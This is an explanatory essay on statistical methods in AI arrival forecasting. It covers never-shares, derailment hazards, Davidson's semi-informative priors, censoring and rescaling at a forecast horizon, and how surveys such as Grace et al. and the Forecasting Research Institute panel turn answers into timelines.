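Some forecasters doubted the technology. One, who worked on large language models, argued that AGI was physically impossible with classical computers and would never come if quantum computers had not produced it by about 2037.

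Another forecaster thought people might prevent AGI, and initially gave a 30% chance to a stable state in which nobody could build it unilaterally. After a reader called that wildly optimistic, the forecaster lowered the figure to 15%, which also covered the collapse of civilisation.

One forecaster put 52% on "never", the highest share in the thread, mostly to account for human extinction or the end of a simulation we might be living in. The software listed this person's median as "above 2100", but a forecast with a 48% chance of arrival has no median arrival date.

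A forecast can also include "never" because of how the forecaster defines AGI. One participant counted only a single agent with general abilities as AGI, so AGI would never arrive by that definition if many separate AI services did most economically useful work instead. The participant gave a combined probability of 15% to this outcome and a catastrophe.

A fixed never-share best represents the chance that AI is impossible, because that is either true or false from the start. Bans and extinctions happen at some date, and they can't prevent an AI that has already arrived. A never-share approximates them well only if they would happen before AI has had much chance to arrive, as with a permanent treaty that governments will either sign or reject this year. If the danger continues for decades, a yearly hazard is more realistic.

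A forecaster can also use both a share for never and a derailment hazard. With a 10% chance that AI is impossible and a derailment hazard of 2% a year, the eventual chance of arrival in the shared example is 90% of 82.6%, or 74%. The chance of arrival by year 10 is 48%.

### How the never-share grows

Suppose that ten years pass without AI. That is more likely if AI is never coming than if it is, so the forecaster should raise the never-share. By Bayes' rule, its value after t years without arrival is

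(1 − π) / (1 − πF(t))

In the shared example, AI eventually arrives in 826 of 1,000 possible futures and never arrives in the other 174. By year 10 it has arrived in 491, leaving 335 where it will arrive later and 174 where it never will. If AI hasn't arrived by year 10, the probability that it never will is therefore 174 out of 509, or 34%. By year 20, AI has yet to arrive in only 76 of the 826 futures, and the probability rises to 70%.

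| Years without arrival | Never-share | Arrival hazard per year | Arrival hazard in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 22% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 34% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| 15 | 51% | 7.3% | 15.0% |
| 20 | 70% | 4.9% | 16.0% |
| 30 | 92% | 1.3% | 17.1% |

When a forecast gives some probability to AI never arriving, the arrival hazard peaks around year 9 and then falls instead of continuing to rise, because each year without AI makes "never" more likely. After ten years without AI, the median remaining wait is 9.6 years, compared with 4.9 in the baseline. After about 14.6 years, "never" is more likely than not, so the forecast no longer has a median.

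Some participants in the LessWrong thread noticed this effect. One objected to a forecast with very little probability just before 2100, because it implied that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2080, it probably never would. Another asked Kokotajlo whether he gave AGI such a low chance if it hadn't arrived by 2040. He estimated roughly 30% from his graph and thought that was about right. He said that by then progress in chips and AI research might have stagnated, or a world war or other disaster might have derailed everything.

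The update is very different if everyone can see when a derailment happens. Suppose the hazard is 2% a year and, after ten years, AI has neither arrived nor been derailed. The chance of eventual arrival is then 88%, up from 83% at the start, because ten years have passed without a derailment and AI is probably closer. With a never-share, the chance would have dropped to 66%.

| Chance of eventual arrival | At the start | After 10 years without AI | After 20 years without AI |
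|---|---|---|---|
| Never-share of 17.4% | 83% | 66% | 30% |
| Derailment at 2% a year, known not to have happened | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Derailment at 2% a year, impossible to detect | 83% | 63% | 24% |

The last row covers derailments that nobody can recognize. A nuclear war would be obvious, but a field that has stagnated permanently may look much like one in a slow decade. In that case, a long wait is evidence of derailment, and the results resemble those with a never-share. Many bans would fall in between, because people would know a ban existed but not whether it was permanent.

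These figures are based only on the fact that AI hasn't arrived. After ten years, forecasters would also see what AI systems could do. If they had doubted that the first breakthrough was possible and then saw it happen, they should lower the probability they give to AI never arriving, even though it still hasn't arrived.

### Forecasts with several components

A never-share splits the future into two cases, but a forecaster can use as many as they like. With weights wᵢ and a separate curve Fᵢ for each case,

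P(arrival by t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

In a timeline forecast, "never" is a case whose probability curve stays at zero. In the LessWrong thread, the AI researcher Ethan Perez gave a 25% chance that people would build AGI by scaling up and combining existing techniques, most likely between 2024 and 2037. He got the 25% by multiplying the chances of three steps: 3/4 for human-level language ability, 2/3 for adding vision and 1/2 for adding the ability to act.

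Perez assigned the remaining 75% to an AGI that needed fundamental breakthroughs. He spread 60 points of this evenly over the years to 2100 and left 15 for later or never. He raised the latter from 5 points after feedback. The 15 points consisted of 5 for not finding the right insights by 2100, 5 for not having enough computing power, and 5 for unknown unknowns, excessive optimism about schedules and the views of sceptical researchers.

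As time passes without AGI, the cases lose probability at different rates. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2037, Perez's first case will have almost no probability left, and the second will have lost about 13 of its 60 points, leaving about 47. The 15 points for after 2100 or never will then be out of a remaining total of about 62, so their share will have risen from 15% to about 24%. Most of this increase would come from the failure of existing techniques, which is weak evidence about whether a breakthrough is possible.

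### Davidson's trials

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, March 2021) also gives some probability to AGI being impossible. Davidson asks what someone should have believed if, since 1956, they had learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived. (The field traditionally dates from a conference at Dartmouth College that year.) He deliberately ignores what AI systems can do.

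In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. The first-trial probability is the chance that someone should have given to success in the first year. A second input, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures change this estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

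1 / (N + n/v)

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which the first trial has a 1/100 chance of success. After 100 failures, the chance for the next trial falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten, because more virtual successes represent greater initial confidence in the per-trial probability of success.

Laplace's rule of succession is the special case with a first-trial probability of one half and one virtual success. After 64 years of failure up to 2020, it gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson rejects the rule because it would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of success within ten years. He prefers a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, based partly on how often other ambitious research projects have succeeded and how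 often new technologies have transformed society.

In Davidson's central case, the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300 and, with one virtual success, falls to 1/364 by 2020. The drop is small because someone who expects AGI to take centuries learns little from 64 years of failure. These inputs give a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson concludes that the failure so far mainly counts against very confident forecasts of early arrival. In his model, only someone who thought AGI extremely difficult before anyone tried would arrive at a probability well below 5% by 2036.

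The yearly chance of arrival falls for the same reason as the uncertain derailment hazard discussed earlier. The number of the first successful trial follows what statisticians call a beta-geometric distribution, because p has a beta distribution and the wait for a given p is geometric. With one virtual success, the chance of no AGI in the first n trials is

(N − 1) / (N − 1 + n)

With N = 300, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived is 50% after about 300 years and 3% after 10,000. Under this model, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, but the average wait is infinite because that chance shrinks so slowly. A model can therefore have an infinite average wait without assigning any probability to AGI never arriving.

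Davidson adds a separate case in which AGI is impossible, and raises its weight for each year without AGI. The following table from his report shows the effect of starting this weight at 20% in 1956.

| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 | AGI by 2036 with 20% initial weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036 if it is certainly possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
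| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

In the last row, AGI would very probably have arrived by 2020 if it were possible, so its absence triples the weight on "impossible". As a result, someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 gets a lower forecast for 2036 than someone who starts with 1/50. Davidson considers such a large update implausible and takes it as a reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

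His overall estimate also uses trials based on the growth of research effort and computing power. If a war closed every AI laboratory and stopped research completely, trials based on research effort would stop too, while trials based on calendar years would continue.

Davidson gives "impossible" an initial weight of 10% in his central and high estimates and 20% in his low one. These weights are intuitive and cover more than strict impossibility. He says he increased them to allow for the possibility that AGI requires so many independent achievements that a century of work would almost certainly not be enough.

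| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

For readers who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025, the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4.6%. The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, since they leave out everything that AI systems have achieved. But they show that the probability of AGI never arriving may account for little of a late forecast. The central estimate leaves 80% for AGI arriving after 2100 or never, although the initial probability that AGI is impossible was only 10%.

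### Telling "never" from "very late"

A long tail can largely replace a never-share. One participant in the LessWrong thread used the rule that AI research has a 50% chance of lasting at least twice as long as it already has. After 64 years of research, this gives a median wait of another 64 years and an 11% chance of waiting more than 500. The participant also thought there was about a 10% chance that AGI would take 500 years or longer, if it came at all. The tail already matched this estimate, so the model didn't need a never-share.

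Davidson's model can produce even longer tails. In one version, each 1% increase in total research effort counts as a trial, and the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. Trials then become rarer, because each further 1% takes longer to add. After 1.2 million years, there is still a 41% chance that AGI hasn't arrived. This version assigns no probability to AGI being impossible, but for practical purposes it gives a large probability that AGI never arrives.

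Medical statisticians have studied the same ambiguity in patients who may or may not be cured. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) credits the standard "mixture cure model" to Boag in 1949 and Berkson and Gage in 1952. If p is the proportion of patients who aren't cured and Sᵤ(t) is the chance that one of them hasn't relapsed by time t, then the chance that a patient chosen at random hasn't relapsed is

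S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t)

This is the never-share model with p in place of π. Cured patients correspond to futures in which AI never arrives. Doctors can't tell which patients are cured, so they have to estimate the proportion from how relapses become rarer over time.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two questions about such an estimate. The first is whether the complete curve would be enough to work out the proportion cured, which it would be for common families of curves, including gamma distributions. The second is whether the data that doctors actually have are enough. They may not be, because every study ends, and a patient who is well on the last day may be cured or may relapse the following week.

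In the 1990s, the statisticians Maller and Zhou worked out how long a study must last to estimate the proportion of patients cured. It must last at least until the latest time an uncured patient could relapse. The share of patients without a relapse then levels off at the proportion cured. In a shorter study, some patients who would relapse later are counted as cured. Suppose we could observe thousands of worlds like the shared example, which has a never-share of 17.4%. If we counted every world without AI at year 10 as one where it never arrives, we would estimate a never-share of 51%. At year 20, we would still estimate 25%.

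The shared example has no latest possible arrival date, so strictly speaking no study of it would be long enough. Because cancers occasionally return after 10 or 20 years, Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, accept a study as long enough if an uncured patient has only a small chance, such as 1%, of relapsing after it ends. Meeting this looser requirement in the shared example would take 33 years.

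Checking whether a study meets such a requirement is hard even with many patients. Maller and Zhou's tests check whether a long time passed between the last relapse and the end of the study. In simulations, *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) found that one of these tests accepts studies that are too short more often than it should. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also describe an analysis of six cancer trials, each at two dates. The early estimates of average survival sometimes differed considerably from the later ones, and nobody could have predicted whether they would be higher or lower.

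AI forecasters are in a much worse position because they can observe only one world, and AGI has not arrived in it. They have no curve that could level off, so they have to base the probability that AGI never arrives on arguments about physics, politics or the risk of extinction. They can use the years without AGI to test that probability only in combination with an assumed baseline.

One forecaster might use the shared example, with a 17.4% probability that AI never arrives. Another might believe that AI will certainly arrive, but that in the same 17.4% of futures it needs a much harder discovery, with a constant hazard of 0.5% a year and so an average wait of 200 years.

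| | 17.4% never | 17.4% very late |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 10 | 49% | 50% |
| Arrival by year 20 | 75% | 77% |
| Arrival by year 100 | 83% | 89% |
| Arrival ever | 83% | 100% |

If we start by thinking both forecasters are equally likely to be right, 20 years without AI should raise our confidence in the first from 50% to only 52%. Even after a century, it should be only 62%.

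## Probability beyond the forecast horizon

Many forecasters don't distinguish between AI arriving very late and never arriving, because their forecasts stop at a date such as 2100. If a model gives AI a 78% chance of arriving by then, the other 22% may represent later arrival, such as in 2150, no arrival at all, or a mixture of the two.

Statisticians call data like this censored, as when a medical study ends before some patients have relapsed. A censored timeline gives F(t) for every date up to the horizon H, but only the total probability, 1 − F(H), for everything after it.

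Readers can still learn a lot from such a forecast. If the shared example stopped at year 20, its median and 90th percentile would stay the same, while its 95th percentile would be given as "after year 20". Readers could also tell that the chance of arrival by year 40 is between 91% and 100%.

### The error of rescaling

Some forecasters want their probabilities to add up to 100%, so they drop the remainder and divide everything else by F(H):

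rescaled chance of arrival by year t = F(t) / F(H)

The next table shows what this does to the shared example.

| Horizon | Arrival by the horizon | Median after rescaling | 90th percentile after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 59% | 5.4 years | 9.0 years |
| 20 years | 91% | 7.7 years | 15.6 years |
| 40 years | 99.7% | 8.4 years | 19.3 years |
| None | 100% | 8.4 years | 19.4 years |

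With a 20-year horizon, rescaling moves the median by about eight months and the 90th percentile by almost four years. It most distorts the late dates, which interruptions also affect most.

The rescaled curve correctly gives the probability of each arrival date if AI arrives within 20 years, but it makes no sense as an unconditional forecast near the horizon. If AI had not arrived by year 19, the curve would imply that it was certain to arrive within the next 12 months, while the baseline gives that a 15% chance.

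Rescaling also removes any probability assigned to AI never arriving. If the chance of arrival by year t is πF(t), dividing it by πF(20) cancels π. A forecaster who is sure that AI will arrive and one who gives "never" 40% would both report a median of 7.7 years, although their actual medians are 8.4 and 16.2. Most of the effect of a derailment hazard also disappears, though the hazard doesn't cancel exactly. At 2% a year, the rescaled median is 7.2 years, while the actual median is 9.3.

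Counting the whole remainder as arrivals in year 20 is a smaller mistake. It doesn't change any percentile up to the 90th, and it lowers the mean of the shared example only from 10 years to 9.5. (If part of the remainder means "never", the true mean is infinite anyway.)

### Older models that stop at 2100

Epoch AI's review of forecasts from around 2022 includes five models that leave very different amounts of probability beyond 2100. The last column of the table below shows the chance of arrival by 2050 divided by the chance of arrival by 2100.

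| Model | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2050, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 78% | 60% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% | 55% |
| Insights still missing | 8% | 15% | 53% |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 8% | 21% | 38% |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 88% | 28% |

After rescaling, Davidson's model seems to give almost as high a chance of AGI by 2050 as Cotra's, although its original figure is less than a quarter of hers. The last model estimates when people could simulate an entire human brain. It gives the highest chance of success by 2100 of the five models, but rescaling would make its chance by 2050 look the lowest.

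In Cotra's model, AI arrives when developers can afford enough computation to train it. Her estimates of the computation needed range from 10²⁴ operations, at the low end of the human lifetime anchor, to 10⁵², at the high end of the evolution anchor. The amount developers can afford grows with better algorithms, cheaper hardware and greater willingness to spend. The model leaves a 22% chance that AI will still be too expensive in 2100. None of the inputs in Epoch AI's summary represents a war or a ban, so those risks need a separate allowance.

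Rescaling Cotra's forecast would move the median from 2052 to about 2046, assuming the probability builds up evenly between 2030 and 2050. It would also give the forecast a 90th percentile before 2100, which it now lacks.

For the models based on long-run historical patterns, Epoch AI suggests that the remaining probability mostly represents futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. If so, most of that probability covers AI arriving centuries later rather than never arriving.

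The opposite mistake is to give the remaining probability dates that nobody stated. Holden Karnofsky left a third of his probability undated, and Epoch AI's gamma curve placed that third after 2100, with a 90th percentile of 2241. He might have meant that, but he might also have thought there was a 15% chance of no arrival, in which case his forecast had no 90th percentile.

### Why the Direct Approach curve levels off

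Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, first released in 2023, also compares the computation AI needs with the computation developers can afford. It gives transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution, a 57% chance of arriving by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median arrival year is 2029 and the 90th percentile is 2084. These figures are now out of date, since they start from an estimate that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million.

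The curve rises by 28 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 but by 6 between 2050 and 2100. The average annual hazard of arrival is about 5.3% in the first period and 1.0% in the second.

The model simulates many possible futures. For each one, it randomly draws a computing requirement and growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms. It then multiplies the money available by the computation a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. Transformative AI arrives in the first year in which the result exceeds the requirement.

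Epoch AI didn't want to assume that training runs would eventually cost more than the entire world economy produces, so each future also has limits. If v is the value without a limit and l is the limit, the model uses

κ(v, l) = l × (1 − exp(−v/l))

When v is a tenth of the limit, this formula reduces it by about 5%. When v is five times the limit, the result is 99% of the limit, and increasing v further barely changes it.

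The formula applies to spending and to algorithms. The maximum spending on one training run has an 80% range from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world economic output. Gains from better algorithms typically stop at a factor of around 100,000. Epoch AI also intended a separate 250-fold limit on gains from specialized hardware.

These limits explain why the curve levels off. Futures with low requirements meet them during the rapid growth of the first few decades. In the others, spending eventually grows only as fast as the world economy, or 1.9% a year under Epoch AI's central assumption. A future with only a tenth of its requirement in 2100 would need about 120 more years of economic growth to close the gap, unless hardware or algorithms were still improving.

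Most of the 9% probability remaining after 2100 likely represents a much later arrival, although some of it could represent no arrival if economic growth stopped. The 9% doesn't represent interruptions. The model continues past trends, and Epoch AI warns readers not to treat its output as the researchers' overall view of when AI will arrive.

The remainder also depends on a judgment about how much training computation is required. Epoch AI started from the amount a model would need to write something like a scientific paper that human judges could not easily tell from an expert's. This amount is a rough upper limit, because developers may find a way to automate the same work with less computation. Epoch AI therefore moved the whole range of requirements closer to 10²⁵ operations, which made late arrivals less likely.

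Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled the graphs for this model so that the probabilities up to 2100 added up to 100%. It then stopped, noting that the graphs had shown the distribution conditional on arrival this century. Rescaling the current figures, which give a 9% chance of no arrival by 2100, would raise the chance of arrival by 2030 from 57% to 63% and the chance by 2050 from 85% to 93%. The median would move by less than a year, but the 90th percentile would move more than three decades earlier, from 2084 to before 2050.

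The post *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* tested an earlier version of the model, taking some of the inputs from the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament about catastrophic risks in which experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments.

| Source of the inputs | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Remainder after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 70% | 76% | 80% | 20% |
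| XPT experts | 49% | 65% | 74% | 26% |
| XPT superforecasters | 38% | 53% | 66% | 34% |

The tournament's organizers also asked participants directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters gave 3.75%, compared with the 53% that the model produced from their inputs, and the experts gave 16%, compared with 65%. People who accept a model's inputs can still doubt that enough computation would produce transformative AI, or expect events that the model leaves out. The model's remainder doesn't include those doubts, so it can be far smaller than the remainder the same people would give if asked directly.

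### What "after 2050" means in the AI 2027 forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic left interruptions out of their simulations of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In April 2025, Lifland's gaps model and the version with FutureSearch's inputs both had a 90th percentile of ">2050". This means that a superhuman coder had not arrived by 2050 in at least a tenth of each model's simulated futures, even without interruptions.

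Some of the delay comes from slower growth in resources. The forecasters assumed that growth in computing power would halve from 2029, as companies struggled to keep increasing their investments, and that human researchers would contribute more slowly after about 2028. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found the forecast for those years implausible. One of the forecasters replied that the slower rates were quick guesses and hardly affected the median, but agreed that such considerations justified a long tail.

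The tail also reflects uncertainty about how capable the AI must be. In the simpler model, which extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete, Lifland's central estimate was that AI had to progress from 15-minute tasks to tasks that take a person ten years of work. That is about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they would take six years, but if each took 10% longer than the one before, they would take 14. Lifland's 80% range for the required task length ran all the way up to 1,200 years, which would take about 30 years to reach at this slowing pace. (These figures leave out the effect of AI speeding up its own development.)

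All of these waits are finite. Every gap in the gaps model is also finite, and progress can slow down but never stops. Every simulated future would therefore produce a superhuman coder if the simulation ran long enough, so ">2050" always means that one arrives after 2050.

The published code stops a simulated future once it has made enough progress or reached a maximum time. Lifland and Jurkovic's text doesn't explain how they count a future that reaches the maximum. The percentiles before the maximum are correct if they record it as a late arrival, but they make the rescaling error if they discard it. They can't have discarded everything after 2050, because Lifland's update in May 2025 gave a 90th percentile of 2095.

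Their final adjustment for geopolitics and the economy is harder to interpret, because the forecast's introduction rules out wars, pandemics and slowdowns. Lifland's 90th percentile after this adjustment is also ">2050", corrected from "2050" four days after publication. Readers can't tell whether that figure includes futures in which a war delayed the superhuman coder by decades.

### Lifland's longer tail

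In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced these simulations with a new model. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median arrival date for an automated coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He then adjusted the median to mid-2032, about 1.5 years later, and the 90th percentile to 2085, 23 years later.

Lifland gave two main reasons for the later dates. The first was that the model might have unnoticed mistakes or limitations. He had made a similar correction to the old model, and by December 2025 he thought the corrected date looked more accurate. He relied less on this reason for the new model because the group had tested it much more thoroughly. The second was that a shortage of training data might slow AI progress, especially if AI-generated data turned out to be a poor substitute.

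He gave no separate reason in the announcement for moving the 90th percentile so far, though he linked to a longer list of adjustments he had considered. Neither of his two main reasons is an interruption.

Percentiles alone could easily mislead readers. In the shared example, a never-share of 5% moves the median five months later and the 90th percentile four years later, because the new 90th percentile is the date when the baseline reaches 94.7%. The difference between the two shifts would be larger with a heavy-tailed baseline. A forecaster who publishes only percentiles should therefore also explain why they changed.

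In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* offered three ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the length of tasks AI can complete, another extrapolates company revenue, and the third, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. If AI makes coders u times as productive, this third method estimates how quickly u − 1 doubles and extends the trend to the level of an automated coder.

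The group considers that level much less uncertain than the task length an automated coder would need. This should make very late dates less probable, since the tail was long partly because the required task length was uncertain. But forecasters still have to allow for errors in the method, which is partly why Halstead leaves a 20% probability for dates after January 2035, not counting the effect of pauses or wars.

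### Surveys that turn three answers into a curve

A survey can separate "later" from "never" by offering both answers, as Müller and Bostrom did. They asked for the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Someone who sees a 20% chance that AI never arrives could give years for 10% and 50% but would have to tick "never" for 90%, so a "never" answer doesn't always mean that the respondent thinks AI is impossible.

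Researchers can include "never" in a median by ranking it after every year. An average can include only people who gave a year, so it leaves out the most sceptical respondents and has the same weakness as a rescaled forecast.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The team fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

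Every gamma curve approaches 100%, so fitting one to each respondent's answers treats AI's eventual arrival as certain. Suppose a researcher gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within 10 years, 36% within 20 and 67% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 1 fits these answers exactly and gives a 90% chance within 103 years and 99% within 206. If the researcher believed AI would arrive within 50 years or never, the curve has converted a 33% chance of no arrival into a chance of arrival after year 50.

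Another researcher might answer 40%, 50% and 50%, believing that if AI doesn't arrive within 20 years, it never will. A gamma curve can't level off at 50%, so the fitted curve will miss at least one of these answers and keep rising towards 100%.

The fitted curves affect the two main results differently. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is well within the 50 years that the survey questions usually covered. The average curve reaches 50% only in 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For respondents who gave probabilities for dates up to 50 years away, all probabilities after 2073 come from the fitted curves, so the 2116 median depends partly on the choice of gamma curves.

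Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the medians are still almost 70 years apart. They told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, but only in the question about tasks. In the 2024 preprint, they suggested that respondents might have expected such a disruption when they answered the question about jobs, and that thinking about particular occupations might have made people more cautious.

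The 2022 survey allows a rough check of the first explanation. Its median date was about 2060 for machines that can do every task and 2164 for full automation. Epoch AI lists a 90th percentile of 2148 for the machines. If permanent disruption were the only difference, it would have to lower the probability of arrival before the end of 2164 from at least 90% to 50%, which requires a never-share of at least 44%. If the disruption were temporary, it would have to delay arrival by about a century in a typical future. Most AI researchers probably don't expect anything so extreme, so disruption probably explains at most a small part of the gap.

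The wording of the question can have a large effect on the answers. In the 2023 survey, people who gave years for fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years expected a 50% chance within 34 years. Both groups had received the same instruction about disruption.

### Open and closed upper bounds

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a question about a date can have an open upper bound, which lets users put some of their probability after the last date in the range. This avoids rescaling, but it doesn't distinguish users who expect AI later from those who think it will never come.

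If the upper bound is closed, users have to fit all their probability into the range. Those who keep the relative chances of the earlier dates the same will scale them all up. In October 2022, according to Epoch AI's review, forecasts from 314 Metaculus users gave AGI a 63% chance by 2050 and 83% by 2100. If the scale had ended at 2100 with a closed bound, rescaling would have raised the chance by 2050 to 76% and brought the median forward from 2039 to around 2035. Users who instead put their remaining 17% on the last few years would have left the median unchanged, but would have seemed to expect a sharp rise in the chance of arrival in the 2090s.

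### Combining an 80% chance with a conditional median

A forecaster can avoid these problems by asking separately how likely AI is to arrive before the horizon and when it will arrive if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both questions in its regular survey of experts, who include computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It published the results for April and May 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

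The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and on the same assumption their median year was 2047.

It would be easy to report that the experts expect AGI by 2050. But if one person gave all of the experts' answers, that person's overall probabilities would be lower:

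| Date | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This person's overall median would be the date when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that date is about 2057. Comparing the conditional median of 2050 with another forecaster's overall median therefore makes the panel look about seven years more optimistic than it is.

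The remaining 20% covers late arrival and "never", but also cases in which AGI in the ordinary sense exists without meeting the survey's definition. That definition requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The system must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It would not qualify if governments banned its sale or if it remained very expensive. The panelists could also disagree about whether a system had met the definition.

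Even the 40% by 2050 is only an estimate of what the typical panelist believes. Each published median is the middle answer to one question, and the panelist who gave it may not have given the middle answer to the other. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100, and their conditional chances of AGI by 2050 might be 80%, 50% and 30%. The published medians wouldn't show which answers came from the same person.

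| Conditional chances, in order, for the people who gave 95%, 80% and 50% | Overall chances by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 50%, 30% | 76%, 40%, 15% | 40% |
| 50%, 80%, 30% | 47.5%, 64%, 15% | 47.5% |
| 30%, 80%, 50% | 28.5%, 64%, 25% | 28.5% |

The two medians are 80% and 50% in every row, but the median overall chance ranges from 28.5% to 47.5%. Multiplying the medians gives 40%, which is correct in the first row, where the people most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That pattern seems likely in a real panel, since someone impressed by recent progress would tend to give higher answers to both questions. To find the actual median overall chance, researchers would have to multiply each panelist's two answers and then take the median of the products.

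## The four methods compared on one baseline

Adding interruptions to a forecast makes AI look further away, while rescaling the forecast at its horizon makes AI look closer. The table below shows both effects on the shared example, using a derailment hazard of 2% a year, a 20% chance of a one-off five-year delay, and recurring five-year delays that start at a rate of 2% per year of work. The last row drops all arrivals after year 20 and rescales the rest.

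| | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26% | 59% | 91% | 8.4 | 19.4 | 100% |
| Derailment at 2% a year | 25% | 53% | 77% | 9.3 | none | 83% |
| One-off delay | 21% | 53% | 89% | 9.5 | 20.8 | 100% |
| Recurring delays | 25% | 55% | 87% | 9.1 | 21.8 | 100% |
| Never-share of 17.4% | 22% | 49% | 75% | 10.2 | none | 83% |
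| Cut off at year 20 and rescaled | 29% | 65% | 100% | 7.7 | 15.6 | 100% |

The median is a poor guide to which method a forecaster used. It is within five months of 9.3 years for derailment and for both kinds of delay, even though derailment prevents AI from ever arriving in one out of six futures and the delays only postpone it.

The last row would be the same if the forecaster had also used a never-share, because rescaling cancels it.

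### Equal chances of arrival, different medians

The derailment hazard and the never-share both leave an 82.6% chance that AI ever arrives, but the median arrival time is 9.3 years with the hazard and 10.2 with the never-share. The never-share removes 17.4% of arrivals at every date, while the hazard removes 2% of those due in year 1, 10% of those due in year 5 and 33% of those due in year 20.

The hazard and the never-share remove the same proportion of arrivals due at about 9.5 years. The hazard removes a smaller proportion of earlier arrivals, so its curve rises above the never-share curve, by at most 4.3 percentage points. It removes a larger proportion of later ones, so the gap gradually closes.

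We could also match the medians. A never-share of about 10% gives the same 9.3-year median as derailment at 2% a year, but the chance of eventual arrival is 90%.

### Equal average delays, different early chances

Both delay models add one year to the mean, but recurring delays mainly affect AI that needs a lot of work. An AI that needs three years of work has a 20% chance of a one-off delay but a 6% chance of a recurring one.

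By year 5, the chance of arrival is 21% with the one-off delay and 25% with recurring delays. The curves cross a little after year 13, and by year 20 the one-off delay gives the higher chance. The choice between them matters for planning the next five years, even though the average delay is the same.

### Shorter and longer baselines

The next table repeats the comparison for baselines with the same gamma shape but means of 4 and 40 years. The derailment hazard is still 2% a year, and the never-share again matches the total chance of derailment. The dates are half the mean, the mean and twice the mean, so that the rows are comparable.

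| | By half the mean | By the mean | By twice the mean | Median (years) | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 4 years, baseline | 26% | 59% | 91% | 3.4 | 100% |
| Derailment at 2% a year | 26% | 57% | 85% | 3.5 | 92% |
| Never-share of 7.5% | 24% | 55% | 84% | 3.6 | 92% |
| Mean 40 years, baseline | 26% | 59% | 91% | 33.6 | 100% |
| Derailment at 2% a year | 21% | 39% | 50% | 83 | 51% |
| Never-share of 49% | 13% | 30% | 46% | 117 | 51% |

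The two medians are only seven weeks apart with the 4-year baseline, so a forecaster can use whichever method is easier, but they are 33 years apart with the 40-year baseline.

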